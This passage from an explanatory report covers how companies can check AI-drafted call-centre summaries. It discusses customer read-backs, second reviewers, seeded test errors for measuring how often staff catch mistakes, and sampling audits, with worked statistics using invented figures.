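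Four short answers might take 15 to 20 seconds to type, or more than half the time that ACC hoped to save on each call. The software could save some of that time by showing only the questions that fit the call. It could also check some details automatically. If the booking system lists Mr Hale's appointment for 16 May and the draft says 14 May, the software can highlight the date in the draft.

### Reading the summary back to the customer

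The customer knows what she said and has good reason to want the note to be right. If the employee reads it back to her as "so your bill is one-five pounds higher, you've lost your job, and billing will ring you by Friday", Ms Reid can correct a mistake before she hangs up. She can also notice missing details that the employee has forgotten. Pilots read instructions back to air traffic controllers for similar reasons.

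Many products write the draft only after the call has ended, too late for the employee to read it out to the customer. The employee can still recap the main points from memory during the call, which puts a clear statement at the end of the transcript for the software to summarise. A system like Airbnb's, which writes notes during the conversation, could give the employee a draft to read out.

Reading a 120-word summary aloud to the customer at 150 words a minute takes 48 seconds, or 40 minutes a day for an employee who handles 50 calls. A 25-word recap takes ten seconds, or about eight minutes a day. The recap is more realistic and covers most of what could cause trouble later. The employee still has to check the final draft, because the software may make a mistake after the recap. Staff also need discretion about sensitive subjects, since someone else may be able to hear the customer's phone.

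### A second reviewer for sensitive calls

A company could require a second person to check summaries that affect someone's income, health or safety. The second reviewer didn't hear the call, so they need the recording. At about six and a half minutes a call, checking 200 of 10,000 calls takes about 22 hours of staff time.

If two reviewers each catch 60% of faulty summaries and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. In practice they will probably miss some of the same errors, because a plausible fabrication can fool both. The first reviewer may also become less careful if they know someone else will check. The second reviewer should therefore start from the recording, without assuming that the first has already found the obvious mistakes.

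The consultant Leigh Coney thinks outsiders may also notice errors that regular reviewers have become used to. American Banker reports that he recommends rotating AI reviews between teams, choosing a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for mistakes and occasionally asking outside experts to review the output.

### Protecting time for the check

Giving staff more time won't necessarily make them check summaries better. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice for pathologists, describes earlier research on time pressure and automation bias as inconsistent, and suggests the effect may depend on the task. An employee could spend an extra 20 seconds rereading the draft without remembering anything new about the call.

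Staff still need time to check summaries, because links are useless to an employee who can't stop to open them. An extra 20 seconds per call would add up to about 17 minutes over a day of 50 calls. Managers would have to not count that time toward the handle-time target, or staff would have a reason to skip the check whenever the queue got long.

A company could try this with half its teams and compare their catch rates with the other half's. If the extra time made no difference, the company could use those 17 minutes for recaps or confirmation questions instead.

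### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

A company can measure the catch rate by putting known mistakes into draft summaries and counting how many reviewers correct. Coney recommends this to banks, according to American Banker. A seeded error has to go into the draft of a call that the employee has just taken, because a practice transcript can't test what they remember. It could work like this:

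1. The software writes the draft as usual and stores an unchanged copy.
2. In a small random share of drafts, it changes, adds or removes one fact and logs the change.
3. The employee reviews the draft and presses save.
4. The software holds the text back from the customer record and checks whether the employee corrected the seeded error.
5. It shows the employee the error, restores the right fact, keeps their other corrections and asks them to sign off the result.

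A seeded error must never reach a real customer record. If the software can't remove the error, it should block the summary from being saved and alert a supervisor. It must also keep the altered draft away from any system that uses summaries to arrange callbacks, send emails or make decisions. The company should test these safeguards on invented customers first.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company seeds 200 errors among 10,000 drafts and reviewers correct 120. The catch rate is 120 ÷ 200, or 60%. A common formula for the 95% confidence interval is:

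Catch rate ± 1.96 × √(catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ number of seeded errors)

Here that is 0.60 ± 0.068, or about 53% to 67%. If a few employees received most of the errors, the real uncertainty would be larger.

The result also depends on which errors the company chose. The same 120 catches could come from this invented mixture:

| Seeded error | Number seeded | Number corrected | Catch rate |
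|---|---|---|---|
| A request that the customer never made | 50 | 38 | 76% |
| A wrong amount or date | 50 | 36 | 72% |
| An offer changed into a promise | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| A missing fact | 50 | 16 | 32% |

If half of the software's real faults are omissions and the rest are evenly split, the catch rate for real faults is closer to 51% than 60%. A company should therefore base its seeded errors on mistakes it has found in its own drafts. It should also avoid seeding too many. If one draft in five contained a seeded error, reviewers might become more alert than usual.

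Even obvious errors can help show how often reviewers miss mistakes. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) used a dataset in which 30 people rated each summary. Each person also judged one example with a very prominent false statement. After the researchers removed everyone who failed this test, 19 to 22 ratings remained for each summary, so about a third of the raters had apparently missed an error that was meant to be easy to spot.

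Staff should know that the company uses seeded errors, but not which drafts contain them. If they aren't told, the first person to find one could reasonably think their employer was trying to trap them. Managers should explain the purpose beforehand and say whether the results can affect appraisals. Knowing about the practice may make staff more careful, which is welcome, but the measured catch rate will then describe normal work only while the practice continues.

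The results are more useful for judging the review process than for ranking individual reviewers. If every reviewer had a 60% chance of catching each error and received five errors, about 9% would catch one or none by chance, or roughly 26 people in a workforce of 300. Coney suggests sharing results anonymously with the whole team and asking reviewers how confident they are, since high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency.

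### Auditing the summaries that staff have saved

A seeded test measures how well reviewers find planted mistakes, but a company needs a sampling audit to estimate how many real mistakes are in its records. An auditor takes a random sample of all saved summaries, including those nobody edited, and checks them against the call recordings rather than the transcripts, which may be wrong.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that auditors check 500 saved summaries and find 12 with a fault that matters. The residual error rate is 12 ÷ 500, or 2.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4%. At six and a half minutes each, the audit takes about 54 hours. The company would need to check about 3,600 summaries, taking 390 hours, to narrow the interval to about half a percentage point either side. A smaller audit can reveal a serious problem but can't reliably detect a small improvement.

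Auditors make mistakes too. In *Real-World Summarization*, experts re-examined a sample of passages that other people had marked as errors and found that slightly over half contained no error. The researchers suspected that people had marked passages as wrong when they couldn't quickly find the information in a long source text. If half of the 12 faults in the invented audit were false alarms, the residual error rate would be 1.2%. If all 12 were real but the auditors had found only 80% of the faults, the rate would be 3%. A second auditor should therefore confirm each reported fault and recheck some of the summaries that passed.

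### How the two measurements fit together

The residual error rate is the share of drafts that are faulty multiplied by the share of those that reviewers miss. If 6% of drafts are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of those, 2.4% of saved summaries are still faulty (0.06 × 0.40 = 0.024). That is 240 in every 10,000 calls, compared with 600 without review.

The calculation assumes that reviewers add no new errors. If they spoiled 0.5% of the 9,400 sound drafts, the number of faulty summaries would rise by 47 to 287. The calculation also assumes that seeded errors are about as hard to find as real ones. If the formula predicted 2.4% but an audit found 5%, the company should recheck both assumptions and how strict its auditors were.

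A company that still has the original drafts can measure the catch rate on real faults directly. Suppose auditors compare 500 drafts and the saved summaries with the call recordings. They find that 30 drafts were faulty and that reviewers corrected 18 of them, a catch rate of 60%. With only 30 faulty drafts, the confidence interval is about 42% to 75%. Errors planted deliberately in drafts give a more precise figure, and the audit shows whether that figure applies to real mistakes. Comparing the drafts with the saved summaries also reveals any correct drafts that reviewers made worse.

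ACC keeps drafts for only ten days, so most of a month's drafts would be gone if a team chose its sample at the end of the month. An edit log like the one Wu and colleagues describe at Airbnb would help. A company that doesn't want to store so much personal data could choose its audit sample every week, keep only the sampled drafts and recordings until the auditors finish, and delete the rest on the usual schedule.
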